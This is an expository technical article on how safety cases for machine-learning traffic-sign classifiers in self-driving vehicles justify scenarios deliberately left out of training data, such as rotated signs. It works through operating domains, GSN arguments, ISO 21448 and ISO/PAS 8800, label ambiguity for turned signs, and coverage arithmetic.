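# Scenarios deliberately left out of a classifier's training data, and how a safety case justifies them

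## The classifier, its operating conditions and its safety case

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a camera image "stop sign" or "30 mph limit". Engineers now build classifiers into machines that can hurt people, and no set of training examples covers everything such a machine will encounter. Some gaps are oversights, but designers also deliberately leave out variations they know occur in the real world, such as a traffic sign that a lorry has knocked round on its post. They then need to explain why the vehicle is still safe. That explanation belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

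*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through much of a safety case for a component of a self-driving vehicle. The component finds road signs in camera images and classifies them, and is intended for use on UK roads. Richard Hawkins, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, wrote the paper, and BSI, the British standards body, published it.

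### Learning from labelled examples

Developers train classifiers of this kind by supervised learning, using a training set of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is its correct label. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an unknown function f produced the labels, so that y = f(x), and describes learning as a search for a function h that comes close to f. A training program adjusts the parameters of h step by step to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far h's outputs are from the correct labels. For images, x is a long list of pixel values. One high-definition video frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels in three colour channels, or over six million values, so developers usually shrink or crop the frame first.

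The purpose of training is to make h generalise to inputs that were not in the training set. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like, so the examples take the place of the written specification used in ordinary software, and a gap in the examples is a gap in the specification. What h does with an input from that gap depends on how the fitting happened to turn out. The output may well be right, but the training data give no particular reason to expect it.

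The traffic-sign component is, strictly speaking, an object detector with a classifier inside it. One learned step draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object in the frame, and a second labels the contents of each box. The output goes to a database of nearby objects, where the vehicle's software combines it with information from other sensors. A decision component uses that database to brake, steer or accelerate.

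### Three datasets

Developers need examples for training and others that played no part in it, since a model can do very well on the data it was trained on and badly on anything else, a problem called overfitting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls for three separate datasets.

The team uses development data to create the model. The same team keeps internal test data out of training and uses them to compare candidate models and decide whether to do another round of development. In the traffic-sign example, the data come from about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and the developers hold back 20% of each class for internal testing.

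People outside the development team assemble the verification data, and the model is tested on them only after the developers have judged it fit for release. The data are kept from the developers because they could add any picture the model gets wrong to the training set. The model would then get that picture right but might still fail on every similar one. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification team to look for realistic ways to break the model, so the set need not mirror everyday driving. Their set has extra images at the extremes of each condition, along with combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems found hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where no real photograph exists, the team alters an existing one (augmentation).

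This independence is limited when it comes to exclusions, because the verification team can only test for what somebody has thought of and usually works from the same list of conditions as the developers. If the list omits a variation, both datasets can omit it, and the test results will look excellent despite the gap.

### The operational design domain

That list of conditions starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate. For a vehicle, it can cover road types, weather, lighting and traffic. Hawkins uses an ODD specification, structured according to the ISO 34503 standard, to define the environment in which the vehicle must be safe. Hawkins also gives a separate, more technical definition of the input, which covers properties like image size and resolution.

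Engineers write an ODD in stages. In the traffic-sign example, they add detail as they learn which features of the environment affect the model's output. Paterson and colleagues hold that designers can derive the right behaviour only from a complete ODD description, and say that how to assure this completeness is still being researched.

### Safety cases and how engineers draw them

Safety cases are older than machine learning, and standards or regulations require them for nuclear power, air traffic control and medical devices. A safety case differs from a folder of test reports because it includes an argument that connects each piece of evidence to the claim it is meant to support. That claim always depends on the setting. For example, a sign detector that is safe on a vehicle with an accurate map may be unsafe on a vehicle without one.

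Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so many engineers draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York devised in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN has six core elements. The examples in the right-hand column adapt the argument patterns of Paterson and colleagues to the traffic-sign component.

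| Element | Shape | What it holds | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | A statement that is true or false | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the smaller claims add up to the larger one | Argue over development, then over deployment |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | The description of the operating environment |
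| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | The vehicle-level analysis identified the right safety requirements |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or a strategy | Why a requirement in image terms captures one in metres |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Test results on the verification data |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The author starts with one claim at the top and splits it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can settle each one. A hollow diamond under a claim marks a branch that the author has not developed yet.

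Two of the rules affect any argument that a missing scenario is harmless. An assumption attached to a claim holds for the entire argument beneath that claim, whereas a justification applies only to the element beside it. The role of a statement such as "twisted signs are too rare to matter" therefore depends on which oval contains it. As an assumption it is unsupported and everything below depends on it, but as a justification it is a reason that a reviewer can ask to have supported.

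GSN is only a way of drawing an argument. SCSC warns that using it does not establish that the argument is true, and recommends that reviewers actively argue against the argument.

### AMLAS, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the safety case of one machine-learning component. The York group published it as guidance in 2021 and as a journal article in 2025. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage runs alongside the development work, produces documents that serve as evidence (including a log of decisions about the data) and ends with a ready-made GSN pattern for the engineers to fill in. If a stage gives a bad result, the engineers return to an earlier one. AMLAS deliberately concentrates on supervised models trained before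 deployment and takes the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle as given, so even a flawless AMLAS argument would inherit any error in that analysis.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with vehicles that are dangerous although nothing in them has broken. An older family of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers other causes of danger, such as a system that fails to perceive its surroundings correctly or copes badly with varied conditions, and its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where these causes matter. It defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning shortcomings in specification or performance. A working camera feeding a correctly running model that has never seen a twisted sign fits that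 description well. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since October 2025.

The Publicly Available Specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both of those standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It states that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low level of risk. It therefore focuses on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, and each manufacturer has to make the case for its own system. ISO describes the scope as mainly machine learning. This document too is due for revision, a status ISO gave it in February 2026. A multi-part standard is in preparation, with general requirements in ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a technical report on which work began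 in June 2026.

### What the traffic-sign component must do

The BSI example illustrates how ISO/PAS 8800 might work in practice. It describes no deployed product, uses a simplified list of conditions, and follows a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. Its numbers help show how the parts of an argument fit together, but they are not evidence about any vehicle on the road.

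The requirements are based on how the vehicle must perform. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable and estimate how many stop signs the vehicle will pass in that distance, which gives a tolerable chance of missing any one of them. Stopping distance determines how early the vehicle must detect a sign. Hawkins derives the first safety requirement from these figures: the component must correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.

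The 5% miss rate is per frame, and the vehicle gets many frames of each stop sign. At 30 mph it covers 80 metres in about six seconds. If the camera delivered ten frames a second, a rate assumed for this calculation, that would make about 60 frames and allow three misses. Scattered misses would do little harm. But a sign at an odd angle stays at roughly that angle throughout the approach, and a model that cannot recognise it may fail in every frame. A component could therefore meet the 95% figure over all frames while missing one sign in twenty completely. Paterson and colleagues write "any stop sign" in their version of the requirement, which suggests that they mean the 95% to hold for each sign. This distinction is decisive for a scenario missing from the training data, even though it hardly shows in an average.

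Two more requirements accompany it. The first limits false detections, because braking for an absent sign risks a rear-end collision. Paterson and colleagues set the limit at under 1% per frame. In the BSI wording, an absent sign must not be detected "with a probability > 99% per frame", which either refers to the model's confidence or is a mistake. The second requires the component to place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

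None of these is in a form that a training program can use, so Hawkins replaces them with a single score, the mean average precision (mAP), and requires at least 0.90 for stop signs. The usual way to compute it goes like this:

1. Compare each predicted box with the true box. Their intersection over union is the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together: 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no overlap.
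2. Count a detection as correct if its label is right and the overlap exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5.
3. Work out precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the real signs that it found).
4. Repeat step 3 while lowering the confidence at which the model reports a sign. Recall goes up and precision generally comes down. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision, between 0 and 1.
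5. Take the mean over the classes of sign.

The score therefore combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. Different mixtures of these errors can produce the same score, so 0.90 does not mean that the model finds 90% of signs. For that reason, Hawkins requires a separate justification that a score of 0.90 ensures that the three original requirements are met, including a calculation that relates box overlap to distance in metres. Rare failures also barely change the score. If the model fails completely on 1% of the stop signs in a test set, its score can still be as high as 0.99.

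A second machine-learning requirement partly answers this. The component must reach the 0.90 across a table of conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Each row is a dimension of variation, a property of the input that changes in service. Engineers choose the rows by examining the operating environment and what is known to cause errors in models of this type. Paterson and colleagues add that the safety case must justify the selection. The levels in these six rows combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than the German collection has images, although some of the combinations could never occur. The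 table has no row for the angle at which a sign stands on its post.

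## What it means to leave a scenario out on purpose

A deliberate exclusion is a variation that the designers can name, that can occur where the vehicle may drive, and that they chose to leave out of the training data. The twisted sign is a deliberate exclusion if the designers knew about such signs and decided to train the model without them.

"Can name" means that two engineers looking at the same photograph would agree on whether the exclusion covers it. "Unusual signs" is too vague for that. No one can tell from the dataset whether the team chose to exclude a scenario or overlooked it, and a model trained without twisted signs has the same parameters in either case.

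### Four things that are not deliberate exclusions

A vehicle should not drive itself in conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of mountain roads for a vehicle developed for highways. Its developers can leave mountain roads out of the training data with little further argument, provided something keeps the vehicle off them. A twisted sign is harder to justify leaving out because it can appear on a road where the vehicle is allowed to drive. An ODD limit protects people only if the vehicle or its operator can tell when the vehicle reaches it. Writing "no twisted signs" into the ODD would fail that test, even though the usual definition, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, allows an ODD to require the absence of certain roadway characteristics. A route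 planner can avoid mountains, but nobody knows about a newly twisted sign until a vehicle is in front of it, and the classifier that has to recognize the sign was never trained on twisted ones.

A condition can also be present but under-represented. Hawkins found too few images of heavy rain in the German collection and added synthetic ones. Signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife were also scarce, so Hawkins merged them into one class. Neither is an exclusion. The team meant to cover heavy rain, and the wildlife pictures are still in the data, although the model can no longer distinguish one animal from another. Even a few examples of a condition allow a rough measurement of how the model performs on it.

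This boundary is less clear for combinations of conditions. A dataset can contain every level of rain and every level of damage but no badly damaged sign in heavy rain. Hawkins and colleagues work through a smaller table for 43 classes of sign, with 16,856 combinations, and imagine a check that finds no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, and want the team to identify them and explain why they are not a problem. The BSI example requires samples of each "viable" combination. This wording is harmless if "viable" means physically possible, but a team that uses it to drop combinations that are merely awkward to photograph has excluded scenarios without saying so.

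If a condition is missing only from the verification data, the model has trained on examples of it and may perform well, but no independent test confirms that. Leaving the condition out of only the training data is much more useful, because the verification team can still photograph twisted signs, for example, and the test results are direct evidence of how the exclusion affects performance. An engineer who writes that twisted signs are "not in the data" therefore needs to specify whether that means the training data, the verification data, or both.

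Finally, some conditions are missing from the training data because nobody thought of them. They affect the model in the same way as deliberate exclusions, but the designers' obligations are very different.

### Known gaps and unknown gaps

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios along two lines. One is whether a scenario is known, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains as prior knowledge of its occurrence in operation. The other is whether it is hazardous, meaning that it causes the vehicle to behave in a way that could lead to harm. This gives four groups:

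| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The model misses a twisted stop sign, and the junction is not on the vehicle's map | The model misses a twisted stop sign, but the map correctly records it and the vehicle stops |
| **Unknown** | The model misses a new kind of stop-type sign that nobody considered, and the vehicle drives on | The model mistakes the new sign for another sign that also requires stopping |

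The new stop-type sign is an example from Abrecht and colleagues. The twisted sign appears twice in the known row because a variation alone is not yet a scenario. The same excluded variation can be harmless at one junction and deadly at another, so designers cannot call an exclusion safe or unsafe without saying where the vehicle is and what other information it has.

In the standard's model of cause and effect, a triggering condition (the twisted sign) activates a functional insufficiency (the model has never learned what such signs look like). This leads to an output insufficiency, here a missed or wrongly labelled sign, which may contribute to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, either alone or together with another component's error, such as an out-of-date map. ISO (2022) uses the term "potential functional insufficiency" for a weakness whose ability to contribute to hazardous behaviour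 is not yet established. A deliberate exclusion starts out in this category, and the designers have to find out whether it can contribute to such behaviour.

They have to do so because known and unknown scenarios need different kinds of evidence. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises the standard, developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios, whereas for unknown ones they must show by statistical testing that the risk is low enough. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out the order of work:

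1. Identify the triggering conditions and evaluate how the system responds to them.
2. If the risk is unreasonable, modify the system and repeat the analysis.
3. If it is reasonable, test the known unsafe scenarios and explore for unknown ones.
4. Evaluate the remaining risk before release, and keep looking for new problems during operation.

A twisted sign that the designers have discussed enters this process at the first step. They cannot skip to the third step and rely on a long test drive without accidents, because the drive may not have included a twisted sign. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to identify any case in which the component meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, and to report it to the people developing the rest of the vehicle. Those people can then add a map check or accept the risk.

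Naming a gap creates work, so a team has an incentive not to find out about scenarios such as twisted signs. The standard counters this by making developers search for unknown scenarios. Any hazardous scenario they find becomes a known one, as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which presents a safety case for a simulated pedestrian-braking system. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. A team can therefore search for a while, find little and stop, and an assessor will struggle to show that it stopped too early.

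### Turned signs and tilted cameras

"Rotated sign" is not yet a good name for an exclusion, because it covers several physical situations.

A sign can turn in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked on a wall. This happens when a bolt fails and the plate swings round, or when the whole post leans to one side. The camera still has a full view of the face, but the face is rotated.

A sign can also turn away from the road by swivelling on its upright post. The lettering stays upright, but the face looks narrower. At 60 degrees from square-on, a round sign looks half as wide as it is tall. At 90 degrees the camera sees only the edge, and beyond that the bare back. The sign may also face a different road, where a vehicle could classify it correctly and follow an instruction meant for other traffic. Hawkins notes that working out which signs are relevant to a vehicle requires understanding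 how signs are oriented, and a better classifier would not solve that problem.

Ordinary driving footage gives the model many examples of signs turned slightly away from the camera, but almost none of signs turned in their own plane. For example, when a correctly mounted sign stands four metres to the side of the camera's path on a straight road, the camera sees it about 3 degrees from square-on at 80 metres and about 22 degrees at 10 metres.

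A tilted camera rotates everything in the frame, including the road and the horizon. Once the detector has cut out the box around a sign, though, a camera tilted by 10 degrees and a sign turned by 10 degrees in its own plane produce nearly the same picture, so training examples of one should help with the other. The risks differ because a loose camera affects every sign that one vehicle passes, while a crooked sign affects every vehicle that passes it until somebody repairs it. The vehicle could also detect a loose camera by checking the horizon. The BSI example already covers the camera in its first data requirement, which requires the images to be representative of the vehicle's own camera, including where it is mounted.

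The exclusion of rotated signs also needs to specify an angle, because many training programs routinely rotate pictures slightly. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), for example, applied a 20-degree range to German signs. Rotation on real roads can also be measured, and *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) did so for Slovenian signs. An engineer can check a photograph against a definition such as "signs turned by more than 20 degrees in their own plane."

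### Is a sign knocked askew "severely damaged"?

Hawkins mentions that a sign's orientation varies from frame to frame, yet orientation is missing from the BSI table. The nearest row is damage, whose levels Hawkins does not define. One could reasonably argue that a sign hit by a lorry is severely damaged whatever its paint looks like, but the plate may be spotless, and a person collecting pictures of "severe damage" may look for dents, rust and graffiti instead.

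People who maintain signs distinguish damage to the post from damage to the face. For *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, Mok, de Silva and colleagues (2026) assembled 970 pairs of images from the records of National Highways, which runs England's main roads. They labelled defects of the post (tilted or fallen, deformed, rotten) separately from defects of the face (detached or insecure, deformed, aged, vandalised, dirty). Under this scheme, a leaning sign has a damaged post but possibly a perfect face. The categories have no obvious place for a firmly attached plate that has swivelled on an upright post. Mok and colleagues also point out that many earlier collections contain only close-ups of the face, without the post or background. A team that took its "severe" examples from such a collection would get plenty of battered signs but might get no crooked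 ones.

The safety engineer could then read "severe damage" and believe that the data cover crooked signs, while the data team reads the same words and never collects any. The completeness check would still pass, because it only compares the data with the rows of the table. This is an unstated exclusion, meaning a variation that is missing from the data and that no document claims to cover or explicitly excludes. It is worse than a deliberate exclusion in one respect, because nobody evaluates a risk that everybody believes somebody else has covered. It may even be worse than a true unknown, since several people in the project may know that signs get knocked round, but nobody adds this to the list used to create the tests.

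ISO 21448 covers this too, since its functional insufficiencies include both technical limitations and what *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls incomplete requirements. A model that performs badly on a declared exclusion has a technical limitation, and the engineers know where it is. Leaving "severe" undefined makes the requirement incomplete. Hawkins calls the table simplified, so the missing row isn't evidence of carelessness. In a real project, one sentence would make the gap a deliberate exclusion: "Damage does not include changes in the angle of the sign."

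### When turning a sign changes its meaning

For some signs, the correct label is itself in doubt, whereas in the cases so far it was obvious and the only doubt was whether the model would predict it.

| Sign as installed | Turn in its own plane | What it looks like afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (octagon with the word STOP) | Any angle | A crooked stop sign |
| No entry (white bar on a red disc) | Half turn | The same sign |
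| Keep right (arrow pointing down and to the right) | Quarter turn clockwise | Keep left |
| Give way (triangle, point down) | Half turn | The outline of a warning sign |
| 60 speed limit | Half turn | "09", which is not a speed limit |

Excluding rotation therefore raises only a question of performance for the stop sign, but also one of specification for the keep-right sign. If a team rotates its keep-right pictures by a quarter turn and keeps their labels, the dataset will contain practically identical pictures, some labelled "keep right" and some "keep left". No function can match both labels, so with the usual loss the model can at best reproduce their proportions. If 99 of every 100 such pictures are labelled "keep left", it will predict "keep left" with about 99% confidence and be wrong about every turned sign. If the labels are evenly split, it will also become unreliable on upright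 keep-left signs.

Other fields can avoid the problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier that detects cancer in chest X-rays and must work on images rotated by up to 15 degrees. Its developers can rotate each image one degree at a time and keep the original diagnosis, because rotation doesn't change whether a tumour is present. The same method could mislabel an arrow, whose meaning depends entirely on its direction.

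It makes very little sense to require a classifier to report the original meaning of a keep-right sign that now points left, because that information is often not in the picture. A person might work out what the highway authority intended from the layout of the junction or from a map, but the classifier has only the contents of a bounding box. It makes sense to place this requirement on the vehicle as a whole.

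The apparent meaning is easier to learn and keeps the labels consistent, but in the worst case it is the most dangerous answer. On a British road, a keep-left sign on a traffic island that has rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise appears to direct drivers to pass on the right, into oncoming traffic. The upside-down 60 has no apparent meaning to report.

The remaining option is "unknown", which a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot report unless its designers add it. That label fits an arrow at an ambiguous angle, but not a crooked stop sign that any driver could read, because the classifier would then miss a legible sign. Since no single answer suits every sign, a workable rule would keep the original label where the turned sign still looks only like the original, and use "unknown" where it now looks like a different sign or no sign at all.

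Labellers should not have to decide how to label turned signs one picture at a time. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, they are trained to label partly hidden signs but have no rule for turned ones, so two labellers could easily give the same photograph different labels. Hawkins and colleagues want a documented process for consistent labelling wherever the right label is a matter of opinion. For turned signs, that opinion concerns what the vehicle will do next, and some mistakes are much more serious than others. They note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 matters more than misreading it as 30. The engineers responsible for the safety of the whole vehicle should therefore decide on the labels, with advice from someone who knows traffic law. They need to do so even if they intend to exclude turned signs from training, because otherwise a verification team that photographs a turned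 keep-right sign will have no correct answer to mark the model against.

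## How designers choose which variations to cover

Leaving out rotated signs can only be a deliberate choice if somebody has first written down rotation as something that varies. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the dimensions of variation.
2. Split each dimension into a few levels.
3. Multiply the numbers of levels to count the combinations.
4. Strike out the combinations that cannot occur.
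5. Rank the rest and collect data for the most important ones first.

A variation can drop out at any of these steps, and often nobody notices that they have made a decision.

### Where the list of dimensions comes from

The ODD is the natural starting point, and ISO 34503, whose structure Hawkins follows, gives engineers a set of headings. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, arrange the ODD of a lane-centring function as a tree, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. They start from one simple set of conditions, such as sunshine, and gradually add attributes until they have covered everything in the ODD that affects the model. An engineer who reaches "scenery" will probably write down "traffic signs", but may well not consider what state the signs are in.

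Guide words are one way to explore that question. They come from Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a method that began in the chemical industry. Analysts list the parameters that describe each part of a system, then pair every parameter with every word on a fixed list, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". They ask what each resulting deviation would mean and whether it could cause harm.

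Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They divided the path from scene to result into seven locations: light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. These locations have 52 parameters in total, and pairing each with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the finished checklist had 947 entries. Nine experts spent a year on it, according to a shorter account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. By the time of Zendel's dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), the checklist had grown to over 1,000 entries.

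One entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines the position of a light source with the guide word "where else", meaning that the light comes from an unexpected place. The analysts noted that this would lower the detection rate of an algorithm trained on older scenes. Combining "where else" with the direction a sign faces would quickly lead an analyst to the twisted sign, but only if someone had already listed direction as a parameter, because guide words only produce deviations from listed parameters.

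The checklist is too long to use as it stands, so Zendel and colleagues had six experts cut it down for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. The experts judged 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not settle the other 106 from the existing test images. They then searched three public image collections for the 289 relevant hazards. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. In the two indoor collections, six stereo algorithms had error rates 1.15 to 1.97 times as high in the areas marked as hazardous as over the whole image. The experts had therefore marked real difficulties, at least among the hazards they could find in the images.

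Field data can add dimensions that designers had not thought of. Hawkins and colleagues describe a team that reviews its model's errors, finds that many occurred in images with bright sunlight, and collects more such images. This method can find only variations that are already in the test images. Maintenance records can also reveal variations missing from those images. For example, the National Highways records that Mok and colleagues used already list tilted posts.

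The other common source of variations is expert review. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose having sensor engineers and safety assessors review a list of things that degrade a camera image. The consultation in their paper is a made-up example, so it provides no evidence of how much such reviewers would catch.

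### How a dimension drops out

Engineers cannot cover every attribute, so they drop those they expect to make no difference. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues keep road surface quality but suggest that ambient temperature may be irrelevant. That is sensible for the scene, since lane markings look much the same at 5 and 25 degrees. Yet the other 2025 paper, largely from the same York group, lists extreme temperature as a camera problem. Both judgements can be right, but a team that considers only the scene will leave out an attribute that affects the camera.

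Designers who borrow a list of variations also adopt its compilers' choices about what to include. The camera paper builds on 30 "noise factors" that specialists drew up from practical experience. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that these cover regular patterns of degradation and leave out corner cases, such as reflections that make a ghost image of an object. Someone who reuses the resulting table without reading that remark will exclude ghost images without knowing it.

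In the lane-centring study, engineers tag each attribute they drop but keep it in the ODD description, because it may turn out to matter later. This also lets a reviewer object to an entry such as "sign orientation: not relevant", when they might not notice that an unlisted attribute was missing.

### Splitting a dimension into levels

Hawkins and colleagues suggest replacing continuous variables, such as rainfall rate and the angle of a sign, with a few discrete levels and giving an argument for the levels chosen. The BSI table shows why that argument is needed. Its levels for obscuration are none, 10% and 50%, so it is unclear where a sign that is 30% hidden belongs, and one that is 80% hidden has no obvious place. The AMLAS example has eight levels and stops at 70%. Where a scale stops therefore also determines what is excluded, though this is easy to mistake for a detail of measurement.

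Designers can choose levels by measuring where a model begins to fail. In the BSI example, Hawkins adds increasing amounts of haze to the test images and finds that the selected model still meets the required score of 0.90 up to 0.5 on the haze scale. An engineer could do the same for rotation by turning pictures of stop signs a few degrees further each time. If the score first fell below 0.90 at 15 degrees, the designers would know that rotation needs a row and roughly where to put a boundary. The result would apply only to the model tested, and further training could change it.

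The camera paper defines some levels by their effect on the AI. The AI can tolerate a "low" lens scratch, while a "high" one impairs detection. These levels are relevant to safety, but nobody can assign a new image to one without knowing how a model responds to it. Other factors are either true or false, so a camera knocked 1 degree out of place and one knocked 20 degrees out both count as "misplaced", although they produce very different pictures.

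### Counting the combinations

The AMLAS example has seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration, which makes 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 conditions. With 43 classes of sign, that becomes 16,856 combinations, or cells. The kinds of weather are clear, light and heavy rain, light and heavy fog, and light and heavy snow. Each picture gets one level per dimension, so the grid has no cell for rain and fog together. Yet Hawkins and colleagues include a rainy, foggy and icy road in another example in the same guidance, where they explain what good verification data should contain. The grid is only an illustration, but it shows that a table's layout can exclude combinations before anyone has judged whether they matter.

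The BSI table avoids this by giving rain and fog separate rows, but this makes the number of conditions much larger. Its 1,728 conditions, combined with the 43 classes, give 74,304 cells. Assuming one labelled sign per image, the roughly 52,000 German images would leave at least 22,304 cells empty, even if no two images fell into the same cell. The developers set aside 20% of the images for internal testing, which leaves about 41,600 for training and at least 32,704 cells without a training image.

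The real number of empty cells would be much higher, because ordinary driving produces thousands of pictures of undamaged signs in fair weather. Suppose that 2% of the images show heavy rain and 1% show severe damage, and that the two are unrelated. The collection would contain 1,040 images of heavy rain and 520 of severe damage, but only about 10 of both, spread across 43 classes. Checking one row at a time would not reveal this shortage. Hawkins breaks down the BSI data by levels of rain, fog and glare, with no columns for ambient light, obscuration or damage.

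Adding a four-level row for rotation would raise the count to 6,912 conditions and 297,216 cells. This gives designers a practical reason to leave rotation out, which they should state if they relied on it.

### Impossible combinations and "viable" ones

Engineers can remove combinations that contradict themselves without losing any coverage, but in practice they also remove some that are merely unusual. The camera paper has six factors for wear and tear, whose states give 144 combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues reduce these to 108 but do not list the 36 they removed. One rule that would give exactly this number is that an impact on the vehicle always displaces the camera. Their table does link the two, but a vehicle can surely take a knock that leaves its camera in place.

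Designers reduce the number of rows much further by sorting the factors into five groups and combining them only within each group. This gives 72 + 36 + 108 + 12 + 24 = 252 rows, whereas combining everything would give about 80 million. As a result, a scratched lens (usage group) never appears in the same row as low light (environment group).

The BSI example requires data for "each viable combination" of the features in its table, and the word "viable" is its only guidance on this step. If "viable" means physically possible, it excludes very few combinations. Glare in the dark is possible, for instance, because the headlights of oncoming cars cause it. An engineer who excluded it because the sun is down would mistakenly remove 432 of the 1,728 conditions, a quarter of the table.

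"Viable" could also mean possible within the ODD. If the vehicle never drives in the dark, the team can drop the "dark" level, which removes a third of the conditions, provided something stops the vehicle at dusk.

A third criterion is whether a variation is worth the trouble of collecting. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use software that proposes missing combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They recommend filtering the proposals by how likely each combination is in real life and how hard it is to acquire. That is reasonable for planning a test campaign, but a rare or hard-to-acquire combination can still occur on the road, so excluding it needs its own evidence.

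A safer requirement would be data for every combination that can occur within the ODD, plus a list of the combinations removed and the reason for each. Even this would not cover the twisted sign, because the table has no row for rotation.

### Ranking the rest and covering pairs

Thousands of combinations remain, and there is no settled way to rank them. Hawkins relies on domain experts to choose the hardest ones for the verification data. The camera paper leaves the problem to future work.

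Pairwise coverage is a popular shortcut. It requires every level of each feature to appear at least once with every level of every other feature. For the BSI table, the count goes like this:

- Rain, fog and glare have four levels each. They form three pairs of features with 16 combinations each, or 48.
- Ambient light, obscuration and damage have three levels each. They form three pairs of features with 9 combinations each, or 27.
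- Each of the first three features also pairs with each of the last three, giving nine pairs of features with 12 combinations each, or 108.

There are 183 value pairs to cover, compared with 1,728 full conditions. Each picture covers 15 pairs at once because it has a level for all six features. A team needs at least 16 conditions, since rain and fog alone have 16 combinations, and a standard statistical design covers every pair with 25. Photographing each of the 43 classes under those 25 conditions would take 1,075 pictures, which is realistic.

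A pairwise set can miss combinations of three or more variations. The BSI experts picked out a partly hidden sign in fog and low light as especially hard. A pairwise set can include fog with low light, fog with a hidden sign, and a hidden sign in low light, all in different pictures, without including all three together. The table has 847 three-way combinations, and 25 conditions can cover at most 500 of them.

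Pairwise coverage also counts only the labels that designers chose to include. Sahu and Carlan measured it for a model that finds railway tracks in camera images, and 712 of 714 pairs of labels were present. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the model's mean intersection over union fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. They found a similar gap in a stop-sign recogniser, which missed 3.33% of stop signs on the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow, which also had no label. The size of these effects depends on how thick the artificial fog or snow is, so they predict real performance poorly, but they show that a model can have a serious weakness even when pairwise coverage is close to 100%.

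Sahu and Carlan add that a single picture is enough to count a combination as covered, though it is very little evidence of performance. To be 95% confident that a model detects at least 95% of signs under one combination of conditions, a tester needs 59 independent pictures with no misses (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). Doing that for all 1,728 combinations would take about 102,000 pictures of stop signs alone.

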